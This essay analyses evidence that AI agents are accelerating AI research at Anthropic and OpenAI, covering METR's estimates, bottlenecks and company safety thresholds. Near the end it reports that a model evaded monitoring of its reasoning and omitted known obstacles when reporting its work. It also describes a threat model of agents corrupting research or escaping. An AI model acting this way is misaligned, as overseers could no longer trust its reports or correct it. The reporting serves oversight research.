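More computing power is the most obvious alternative cause. Anthropic uses far more of it every year, but steady growth can't explain a change of slope. If every doubling of training compute adds the same number of points, and compute doubles at regular intervals, the score rises in a straight line. Compute could bend the line upward only if its growth sped up.

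Suppose, again with invented numbers, that compute grows fourfold a year and accounts for eight of the old 15 points, while better methods account for the other seven. Each doubling of compute then adds four points. If methods still contributed seven points, compute would have to contribute 22 to raise the total to 29. That would take five and a half doublings, or about 45 times as much compute every year. Anyone with access to the training records would notice such growth. METR had figures for training compute in many areas, which helps explain why it was confident in ruling out faster compute growth as the cause.

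That finding doesn't fully answer Ord's objection. If a company trained one much larger model every two years, its training compute would grow steadily on average, but a year that included the larger model would still show faster progress than a year that didn't. We need results from the models that come after Mythos to settle the objection.

METR's published finding also covers training compute alone, so it doesn't show how much the compute used for experiments contributed to progress. If that contribution was large, some of the apparent effect of AI may come from having more chips for experiments.

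### Where the 80% comes from

METR guesses that most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80%, is due to AI. Rodriguez says METR reasoned partly by elimination. A hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think any of them could explain why it had lasted so long.

Ruling out causes one at a time is a weak method when several act together. A breakthrough could start an acceleration, more experiments could extend it and new data could keep it going, even though none could have sustained it alone. The argument would be much stronger if METR could publish how much each cause had contributed.

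The timing fits better, because Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude had become good enough to write code by itself for hours. But a better agent first has to help someone find an improvement, which then has to go into a model that Anthropic trains and tests. dprkay expects this to take a fairly long time. If agents were the cause, the scores should have risen some months after the agents improved, not at the same time. METR's conclusion allows for this delay, because METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

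Some researchers also told METR they thought AI had greatly sped up their part of the work. One said people found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR saw early signs of autonomous research in several parts of the training process. These accounts show how agents could speed up progress, which the benchmark scores alone can't show. They don't show that the effect is large enough, and staff at a company that sells agents may be inclined to credit the agents.

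A better test of the cause would compare areas within the company. If agents helped much more with reinforcement learning than with pretraining, progress in reinforcement learning should have sped up more. A similar comparison could use when different teams adopted agents. Neither would be a proper experiment, because teams with easily automated work may also have had more room for improvement. But if the areas that used agents most were consistently the ones that accelerated, that would be hard to explain any other way. Anthropic gave METR relevant data, including surveys by team and a history of efficiency in each main stage of training.

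### How much faster AI made progress

If the rate of progress rises from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's added contribution is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Without it, the rate would be 1.9 − 0.72, or 1.18. AI therefore multiplied the rate of progress by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6, which makes progress about 60% faster rather than 80%.

The next table repeats this for METR's main estimate and for the two ends of the range it considers plausible.

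| Overall acceleration | If AI caused half of it | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.31 | 1.61 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.14 | 3 |

The results range from a hard-to-notice effect to a tripling. At the low end, the size of the acceleration matters more than AI's share of it, while both matter a great deal at the high end.

A percentage share is also ambiguous when causes multiply each other. In the main example, AI multiplies the rate of progress by 1.61 and everything else multiplies it by 1.18. Removing AI would eliminate 80% of the increase, but AI alone would have produced only 68% of it. Both figures are correct answers to slightly different questions, so it would be a mistake to argue over whether AI's share is 70% or 80%.

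The effect would be somewhat larger if measured against having no AI at all, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

AI would have to make researchers about 2.4 times as productive to make progress 1.6 times as fast, according to the rule Kwa (2026) uses to convert gains in researchers' productivity into overall progress. That is close to his central estimate of the productivity gain for the spring, which is 2.5 times, though the match may be a coincidence.

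Other assumptions give a much larger number. Suppose half of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI doesn't change. Research would then have to contribute 2.2 times as much to make total progress 1.6 times as fast. If research also has steep diminishing returns, so that four times the work brings only twice the results, this would take nearly five times as much work.

On the same assumptions, a 12-fold increase in research work would make progress only 2.2 times as fast. Staff who report enormous gains in their own output may therefore be more accurate than a doubling of the pace of progress suggests. The calculation can't confirm their reports, since its inputs are invented, but it shows how output can grow much more than the pace of progress. Further gains in agents' ability could also speed up progress less than hoped if training compute or diminishing returns limit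 it.

### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR is worried about. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision,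 though it is still weighing the pros and cons. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its models are improving.

His argument is persuasive for details of training methods. If agents had found a much better way to do reinforcement learning, publishing it would help every rival. But the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and his argument is less persuasive for the overall size of the effect. A table of AI's estimated contribution in each quarter would show the public whether that contribution was growing, without teaching rivals much about how to train models.

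The commercial motive also makes the stated safety motive harder to trust, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and the same redactions would serve both purposes. A second group of evaluators could check the evidence without publishing it, which would protect the company's methods and make readers less dependent on one team. thezvi supports a stronger measure, the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

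Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's team had substantial disagreements, and most but not all of the staff on the project concluded that progress had roughly doubled. Publishing the evidence would therefore let more people argue about it, but it might not produce agreement.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates. It has also criticised Anthropic openly. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusions and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),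 a companion to the November report, disagreed with the company about whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed an early-warning threshold.

Several well-informed people changed their minds because of the assessment. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and now says he was seriously wrong. These reactions show that the finding was surprising and that these people trust METR, but they aren't separate evidence that the finding is correct, because they were mostly responses to the same redacted report.

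### One company

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and no outside group has published a similar study of OpenAI or Google. OpenAI is an important comparison because its researchers also use agents heavily. If agents were enough to double a company's pace, OpenAI should have sped up again in 2026. But nostalgebraist reads the public scores as showing that OpenAI's trend has stayed roughly straight since the break in 2024.

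That could mean Anthropic's acceleration had another cause, or that Anthropic uses agents more effectively. OpenAI's unreleased models might also show an acceleration that its public ones don't, as happened to some extent at Anthropic. An outside team with the same access to OpenAI could check this. If the slope had risen at OpenAI too, without faster growth in training compute, it would be much harder to explain Anthropic's result as a late start or a single large model.

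## How to judge whether limits would stop the acceleration

Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, it may be close to slowing down. Improvements could get too hard to find, chips or data could run short, checking could take too long, or the gains could stay confined to a few kinds of task. If a limit pushes loop strength below 1, models keep improving but the acceleration no longer sustains itself. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill reviewed most of these limits and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

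### Improvements that get harder to find

Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate it at about 1, because each year algorithms became roughly three times as efficient and laboratories roughly tripled their staff and chips. On those figures, laboratories had to triple their effort every year to keep the same rate of progress.

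If agents did all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubled their number, a return of 1 would put loop strength exactly at the threshold. Even with full automation, a small error in the estimate would change the conclusion about whether improvement would sustain itself.

Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of threefold, 3.5-fold and tenfold. A fourth estimate they cite, for pretraining methods, is 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If effort triples each year, a 2.5-fold gain means a return of 0.83, and a tenfold gain means 2.1.

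Forethought argued in 2025 that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI had automated the research. Its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds that if better software isn't enough, AI could also improve chip technology and expand chip production. Forethought thinks a feedback loop through software alone, or through software and chip technology, is more likely than not to accelerate, and that one that also includes chip production is very likely to do so eventually. The larger loops take longer to complete, so society would have more time if acceleration depended on them.

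Diminishing returns would appear in a laboratory's records as effort growing faster than before while efficiency grows at the old rate. If effort grew fivefold a year and efficiency still tripled, the return would have fallen to 0.68. Some of OpenAI's effort is growing much faster than that. The share of its research computing power that runs internal coding agents rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. But a few months of such figures can't show much about returns, because improvements reach finished models some time after the work that produced them.

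### Experiments that need chips

An agent can propose an idea in seconds, but finding out whether it works usually means training a model. Research seems to depend heavily on such tests. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

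More researchers help only as far as their work can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Kwa applied to coding and other research work. Here the two inputs are research labour, L, from people or agents, and experiment compute, E. If both start at 1 and matter equally, a standard formula is:

research effort = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

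At σ = 1, this becomes the square root of L × E. The table shows how much research effort increases when a laboratory adds labour.

| σ | 10 times the labour, same chips | 100 times the labour, same chips | 10 times the labour and 10 times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 10 |

When labour substitutes poorly for chips, ten times the labour adds only 26% to research effort, and another tenfold increase adds almost nothing. At σ = 2, a hundred times the labour raises research effort 30-fold, while multiplying chips by a hundred as well would raise it 100-fold. These results also depend on giving labour and chips equal weight. By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour had a weight of one third, ten times the labour would raise effort 2.2-fold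 at σ = 1, instead of 3.2-fold.

Nobody has a reliable value for σ. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative price of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Ryan Greenblatt uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This assumes that σ is 1, and it means that ten times the labour with the same compute produces 3.5 times the progress.

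Much of the uncertainty is about whether experiments have to grow with frontier models. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. If a useful experiment always takes 1% of the compute of a frontier training run, the number of experiments a laboratory can run falls by about a quarter each year, assuming its chips grow at the world's rate. If small experiments are good enough, the number grows 3.3-fold a year.

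Better judgement can also replace some experiments. On short research problems, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best experts' scores with less than half the chip time. Each problem needed only one chip, so the result may not hold for questions about very large models. A laboratory short of chips would also have more reason to look for methods that work in small training runs, as academics already do.

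To find out cheaply whether compute is becoming the limit, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. At σ = 1, doubling either one adds 41%. At σ = 0.5, once labour has grown tenfold, doubling it again adds only 5%, while doubling compute adds 83%. If managers' estimates for labour and compute diverged like this from one year to the next, that would be a clear warning. A randomised trial would be better evidence, but giving teams different amounts of labour and compute is expensive.

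A company can also avoid the limit by buying more chips. Replying to METR on this point, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion. Counting this increase, he argues, reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The share falls this far because, in Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%.

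An incentive to buy chips doesn't show how many Anthropic bought. It's also unclear whether to credit AI or the chips, since on this account the company bought the chips because AI had made them more useful. This matters a lot for judging whether the acceleration sustains itself, because chips from outside the loop don't count. If Tadepalli is right, progress would slow once the company could no longer increase its research compute so quickly. He concludes that the result favours rules restricting that compute.

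### Training, research and customers on the same chips

Research agents run on chips that a company could otherwise use to train models or serve customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* shows how this tradeoff affected OpenAI in 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the company had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year. If GPT-5 had followed the trend of each GPT model being roughly 100 times as large as the last, training it would have taken around half of those chips for three months. By one estimate, OpenAI was already using 44% of its computing power to run models, so the training run would have left very little for experiments.

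You considered it unrealistic to build a model 100 times larger every two years, because computing capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. Doing so every three years would still require nearly fivefold annual growth. If chip capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes almost four years.

Better algorithms partly make up for this by getting more capability from the same chips. But Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithmic gains have been larger in large training runs. The economists give an extreme example in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more compute. In that case, agents could discover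 much better algorithms that laboratories lacked the compute to benefit from.

The reply is that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because companies kept building larger runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different methods. Serving customers competes with research for chips in the short run but supports it later, because the revenue pays for more chips.

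The supply of computing power could still fall behind. In its June report, Anthropic listed chip fabrication, power-grid expansion and the bandwidth between chips as possible limits, though it thought a stall was unlikely. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, far less than the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to computing power. A real shortage would show in how a company rations its chips. It might restrict its own researchers' use of agents, limit paying customers, or postpone a training run it already knew how to carry out.

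### Data

Better algorithms may not help if models run out of good data to learn from. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, goes further and argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". He attributes much of the apparent improvement in methods to better data, such as text that developers have filtered more carefully.

Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time boost, because a company can remove the bad text only once. Material for later training is easier to expand. Reinforcement learning uses environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring the answers, and AI may be able to build more of them. They also cite a study that found that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely.

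A shortage of training data would probably affect some subjects more than others. Naam points out that in formal mathematics and much of programming, machines can generate unlimited practice material and check the answers almost perfectly. He also notes that even the strongest models need far more training data than people do. The first sign of a shortage should therefore be that models keep improving at mathematics and code but level off at work that depends on expert judgement. A laboratory's spending on data for each gain in capability would be a more direct measure, but the companies publish almost nothing about it.

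### Results that take time to check

Faster research doesn't help much if the results then have to wait for a training run or for a person, as code at Anthropic waits for review. Some delays would remain even if no people were involved, and they limit how short the generation time in Forethought's analysis can get.

Suppose one generation of models takes 12 weeks, with six weeks of research, four of training and two of testing. If agents do the research ten times as fast, the cycle still takes 6.6 weeks. Making the research instant would save only about four more days.

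Companies don't have to do these steps in order. Agents can keep working while a model trains, and they can test many ideas on small models first. Anthropic also argues that even if Claude never develops good research taste, each person can direct far more work than before, which implies "compounding acceleration". The claim that each person can direct far more work is convincing. If directing takes 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, people become up to 20 times as productive under Amdahl's law. But that gain has a ceiling, so it compounds only if each new model also reduces the time people spend directing.

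If checking became the limit, the time between generations would stop shrinking even as agents got faster, and finished results would pile up unread. A company under pressure might instead check less. Few results would then be waiting, but the problem would appear later as more faults in released models or more improvements that fail when someone repeats the experiment.

### Gains that stay narrow

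Agents may speed up only some parts of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. They take the agents' early plateau in the NanoGPT speedrun as a sign that the loop in which cheaper agents do more research is currently weak.

If AI improved at AI research but not much at other work, it would affect the economy less, but this would not stop the loop. A narrow system might also discover something with broad uses. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an agent that, while trying to raise a benchmark score, finds a way for models to learn from very few examples and to keep learning after release.

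A laboratory could check whether gains are staying narrow by recording which kinds of algorithm its agents improve. If nearly all the gains were in running costs and almost none in how models learn, that would suggest the loop might not sustain itself. Rising scores on programming and optimisation, with little change on open-ended problems, would suggest that the wider effects might be limited.

### A calibration that comes out at about half

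Instead of examining each limit separately, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop. They multiply three numbers:

- The return to research, which they take to be 1.
- The proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This number is almost unknown.
- The number of ECI points that a gain in algorithmic efficiency brings. They assume that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling training compute, and this gives 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain, or 4.5 points per doubling.

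The product reaches the threshold of 1 when each point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so on these figures Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

They then estimate loop strength from what has happened so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. For the end of the period, they use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Loop strength is ln(4)/16 × 6.5, or 0.56, which they describe as "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration.

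The fourfold figure is generous. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt writes that, taken literally, it means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but with every technical employee doing four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. He thought this very unlikely. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The poll also asked about Claude Mythos Preview, while the last of the 16 points is for a different model.

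The next table shows how loop strength changes with the uplift and with the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, if research effort still triples each year.

| Uplift over 16 points | Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold, and it fits badly with the other numbers. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, the 6.5 in the formula would imply a rise of about 25 ECI points a year. Threefold efficiency growth, with the same growth in compute, implies about 17. That is much closer to the roughly 15 points a year that Anthropic's version of the index gained before October 2025.

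A more serious weakness is that 9% is an average over more than a year, but the threshold depends on how much the next point adds. Suppose uplift doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 17% in the formula's terms, and the loop strength would be 1.13. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In the note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

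### Naam's estimate

Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop, at a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. He cites diminishing returns and evidence that agents contribute less to real research than benchmarks suggest.

For the second point, Naam relies mainly on OpenAI's chart of internal research tasks. Agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that over the first seven months of 2026, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that they did no better in July than over the whole period. Based on ECI scores, he would have expected about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 16 times as long. He adds that Anthropic found no research tasks that AI completed fully autonomously.

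Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's. A larger problem is that the chart shows how well agents work alone, while the strength of the loop depends on how much more research gets done when models improve. Agents could need help with every task and still form a strong loop if each new model greatly increased what people achieved with them. The lack of improvement in July is therefore more relevant than the 15 minutes. But researchers tend to give better models harder work, which can hide progress even among tasks of the same length.

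The three-part calibration can be used to compare the two estimates. If Naam accepted the calibration's other two inputs, a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would mean that each ECI point adds only 1.5–3% to research effort. Over 16 points, research would have become 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, compared with four times in the economists' generous case. The most important input is therefore how much research a better model adds, which also has the least evidence behind it.

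### What METR's finding changes

Both calculations predate METR's November report on Anthropic. METR considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, according to a passage thezvi quotes. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own, in a response ETV Bharat reproduces.

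METR saw records that Naam and the economists had not, so its finding deserves more weight than their general arguments about chips and data. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it says it isn't confident in its current assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see which limits came closest to mattering.

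The finding is also compatible with a weak loop. A company that keeps adding chips can continue to improve its models, and even improve them faster for a while, with a loop strength well below 1. METR looked for limits that would prevent further progress, while Naam and the economists asked whether progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

The same calculation applies to METR's measured acceleration. If AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast, this speedup took at least 1.6 times the research effort, and perhaps nearly five times. Anthropic's index rose about 29 points in the year, but the gain in research may have come mostly towards the end, so the table includes a case in which all of it came in the last ten points.

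| Research effort added by AI | Loop strength if the gain came over 29 points | If it came over the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 5-fold | 0.36 | 1.05 |

If the gain came steadily, Naam's estimate that the loop is "5–10 times too weak" falls to about three to nine times too weak. A doubling in the pace of progress therefore doesn't refute him. But if the gain was large and recent, the loop is already at the threshold. These figures treat points on Anthropic's index as ECI points. They are probably a little low, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner.

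Judging whether limits would stop the acceleration requires measuring how much research each new model adds. Neither Naam's later essay on internal tasks nor Greenblatt's change of mind after METR's report provides that measurement.

When a laboratory has a new model ready, it could measure this by giving the model to randomly chosen research teams while the others keep the old one for a few weeks. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a trial of this kind. A difference of 15% between teams would be hard to detect if the models were only one ECI point apart. With a gap of five points, teams using the new model would have to do about twice as much research for the loop to reach the threshold, and that difference should be visible even with a modest number of teams.

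## What companies have promised to do at their own thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that names dangerous abilities a model might develop and sets out what the company will do about them. All three cover AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes it because models that can improve AI could lead to helpful abilities sooner but also make AI systems harder for people to control. The companies set their own thresholds and decide for themselves whether a model has reached them.

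### The thresholds in the three frameworks

The OpenAI rows below paraphrase the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The Anthropic row follows the summary of the company's safety planning in therandomarchivist's *2027*. The Google rows paraphrase the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

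| Threshold | A model reaches it when | What the company does | Relation to self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meets its High security standard and has sufficient safeguards before release | Measures help at one moment, so a one-off gain is enough |
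| OpenAI, Critical | It can do AI research by itself. The signs are an agent better than human research scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | The fivefold pace could come years after acceleration starts to sustain itself |
| Anthropic | It could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields including AI | Argues in a published risk report that the risk is acceptable | A doubled pace could be temporary |
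| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Tightens security and reviews the safety case before release or large-scale internal use | A faster pace could be temporary |
| Google DeepMind, automation | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Requires stricter security and the same review | Full autonomy doesn't guarantee acceleration |

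None of these thresholds depends on whether the growth rate would keep rising without more staff or chips. A company could therefore reach one too early or too late for it to serve as a warning of self-sustaining acceleration.

A warning could come years after progress starts accelerating by itself. In the earlier example with a loop strength of 1.4, the growth rate is proportional to S^0.2, where S is the level of software. The growth rate doubles only once software has improved 32-fold, which takes almost four years. A fivefold increase in the growth rate requires a 3,125-fold improvement and takes about six years. OpenAI's other sign of Critical capability, an agent better than human scientists, might appear sooner.

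A false alarm is also possible, because a one-off gain from a better coding tool could double the growth rate for a while.

OpenAI's High threshold is the easiest to reach. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considered it low enough that models below it aren't frightening in this category. OpenAI announced its automated research intern in September 2026 and first released a model rated High in November, an order that fits a modest threshold.

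OpenAI's promise for Critical capability is much stronger than its promise for High, but less definite. According to All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, OpenAI said in 2025 that High capability requires safeguards before release, and that Critical capability also requires them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified what it would do at Critical.

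OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity suggests that a Critical rating for self-improvement might bring a delay while the company worked out its safeguards, rather than a long halt. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after concluding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. By November it was selling two models that it rated Critical in cybersecurity, with safeguards it considered sufficient.

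### OpenAI's first High rating for self-improvement

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rated all three GPT-5.6 models below the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets that threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, does not, according to passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the same ratings the day after the system card's date.

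OpenAI calls Astra its first externally released model at this level. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached the level earlier. This matters because a company can use a model for research long before selling it.

OpenAI used five tests:

- Internal Research Debugging gives the model the code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and asks what went wrong.
- KernelGen 1P asks for a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip, with the same output.
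- NanoGPT asks the model to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
- PostTrainBench Lite asks it to improve an existing language model at one task through further training, within fixed limits on time and computing power.
- MLE-Bench Revised asks it to train a model on data from a machine learning competition, then ranks the predictions against reference solutions.

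The two models differed most visibly on NanoGPT. therandomarchivist reports that Astra cut the training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%. Astra's version therefore ran about 1.75 times as fast as the starting code, and Sol's about 1.17 times. As with Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up, the result depends on how much waste the starting code contained, so it can't show how much Astra would speed up a frontier training run.

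thezvi calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump, but notes that the two models were very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A general index might therefore miss a difference that matters for AI research. Or the NanoGPT test might exaggerate a small difference, if Astra could find a few large savings that were just beyond Sol's reach.

These tests show whether a model can do certain engineering tasks, but the High threshold is about how much the model helps OpenAI's researchers. A model could pass all five tests and still save little time if people had to spend hours explaining each task and checking the results. thezvi thinks the tests are good enough when combined with experience from internal use. Relying on that experience makes the rating partly a judgement by people at OpenAI, which outsiders can't repeat.

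The tests have also changed. OpenAI used four tests for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and only one of them, MLE-Bench, is among the latest five, in revised form. Replacing tests that have become too easy is sensible, but it makes it harder to see how close earlier models were to the threshold.

An outside test, RSI Arena, resembles PostTrainBench. According to therandomarchivist, ten AI agents each received a base language model (one that has only been pretrained) and a budget for experiments. All ten turned the model into a working assistant. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and a reference assistant. The results are further evidence that agents can carry out known training methods, a skill OpenAI also emphasises in its tests.

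### What followed the rating

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its High rating. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring, tightened its filters for dangerous requests and offered the model to paying ChatGPT subscribers. Developers could also buy access, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists input and output prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra.

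This is consistent with the framework, because the High threshold requires protection against severe harm and doesn't limit how fast OpenAI may do research. But cheaper access could also help other developers with their own research, and a safeguard that stops hackers from misusing the model wouldn't affect that.

OpenAI's threat model concerns what a research agent might do inside the company. In the passages thezvi quotes, one danger is that a model corrupts research that later decisions depend on. It could change evaluation results, produce bad training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Each of these actions might look like ordinary work, and the harm might appear only in a later model. Another danger is that an agent obtains passwords or a copy of a model and starts running without permission.

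OpenAI says it responded with more monitoring for misaligned behaviour and stronger containment during internal training and testing. Yet the same system card reports that Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and that both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. These findings are especially worrying for a research agent, because if it doesn't report a fault in an experiment, researchers may build the next model on a false result.

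thezvi concedes that monitors could probably still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both the agent's reasoning and its actions. He doubts that the safeguards would be enough when they mattered most. His doubt is reasonable, but the evidence he cites concerns particular tests, so it doesn't show how often such an attempt would succeed at OpenAI.

### Anthropic's doubling test

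Anthropic has used a doubling of the pace of progress as its test for "dramatic" acceleration. In April 2026 it wrote that AI's effect was well short of this, and its August risk report still put the effect below a doubling. The later system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated an overall acceleration of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7 times. METR's figure in November was 1.9 times.

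Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the November report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Whether she is right depends partly on which quantity must double to meet that threshold.

If the test counts the whole increase over the earlier pace, Anthropic was about at the threshold by October, with METR's uncertainty range extending to both sides of it. If AI itself has to double the pace, METR's main estimate falls short, because with AI responsible for 80% of the increase, progress was about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI's added contribution. At the same 80% share, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier pace to meet this stricter test. METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure that high, but it isn't METR's best guess.

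The stricter reading is a better test of what AI can do, because it excludes gains from a larger training run or a human breakthrough. The looser one is easier to measure, and it may matter more for safety researchers, because faster progress, whatever its cause, leaves them less time to study each model. A company that doesn't choose between them beforehand can pick the more convenient one after it sees the results.

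Anthropic's response to METR didn't resolve this, because co-founder Sam McCandlish gave no exact figure for AI's effect. The 14-day wait Anthropic adopted on 30 November applies to each new frontier model, whether or not the company has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic seems to expect the question to become urgent. According to therandomarchivist, the company considers it plausible in its safety planning that AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

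### METR's review of the February risk report

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows that the company reached a reasonable conclusion by a poor argument. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey about how its staff used Opus 4.6.

METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were poorly worded. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

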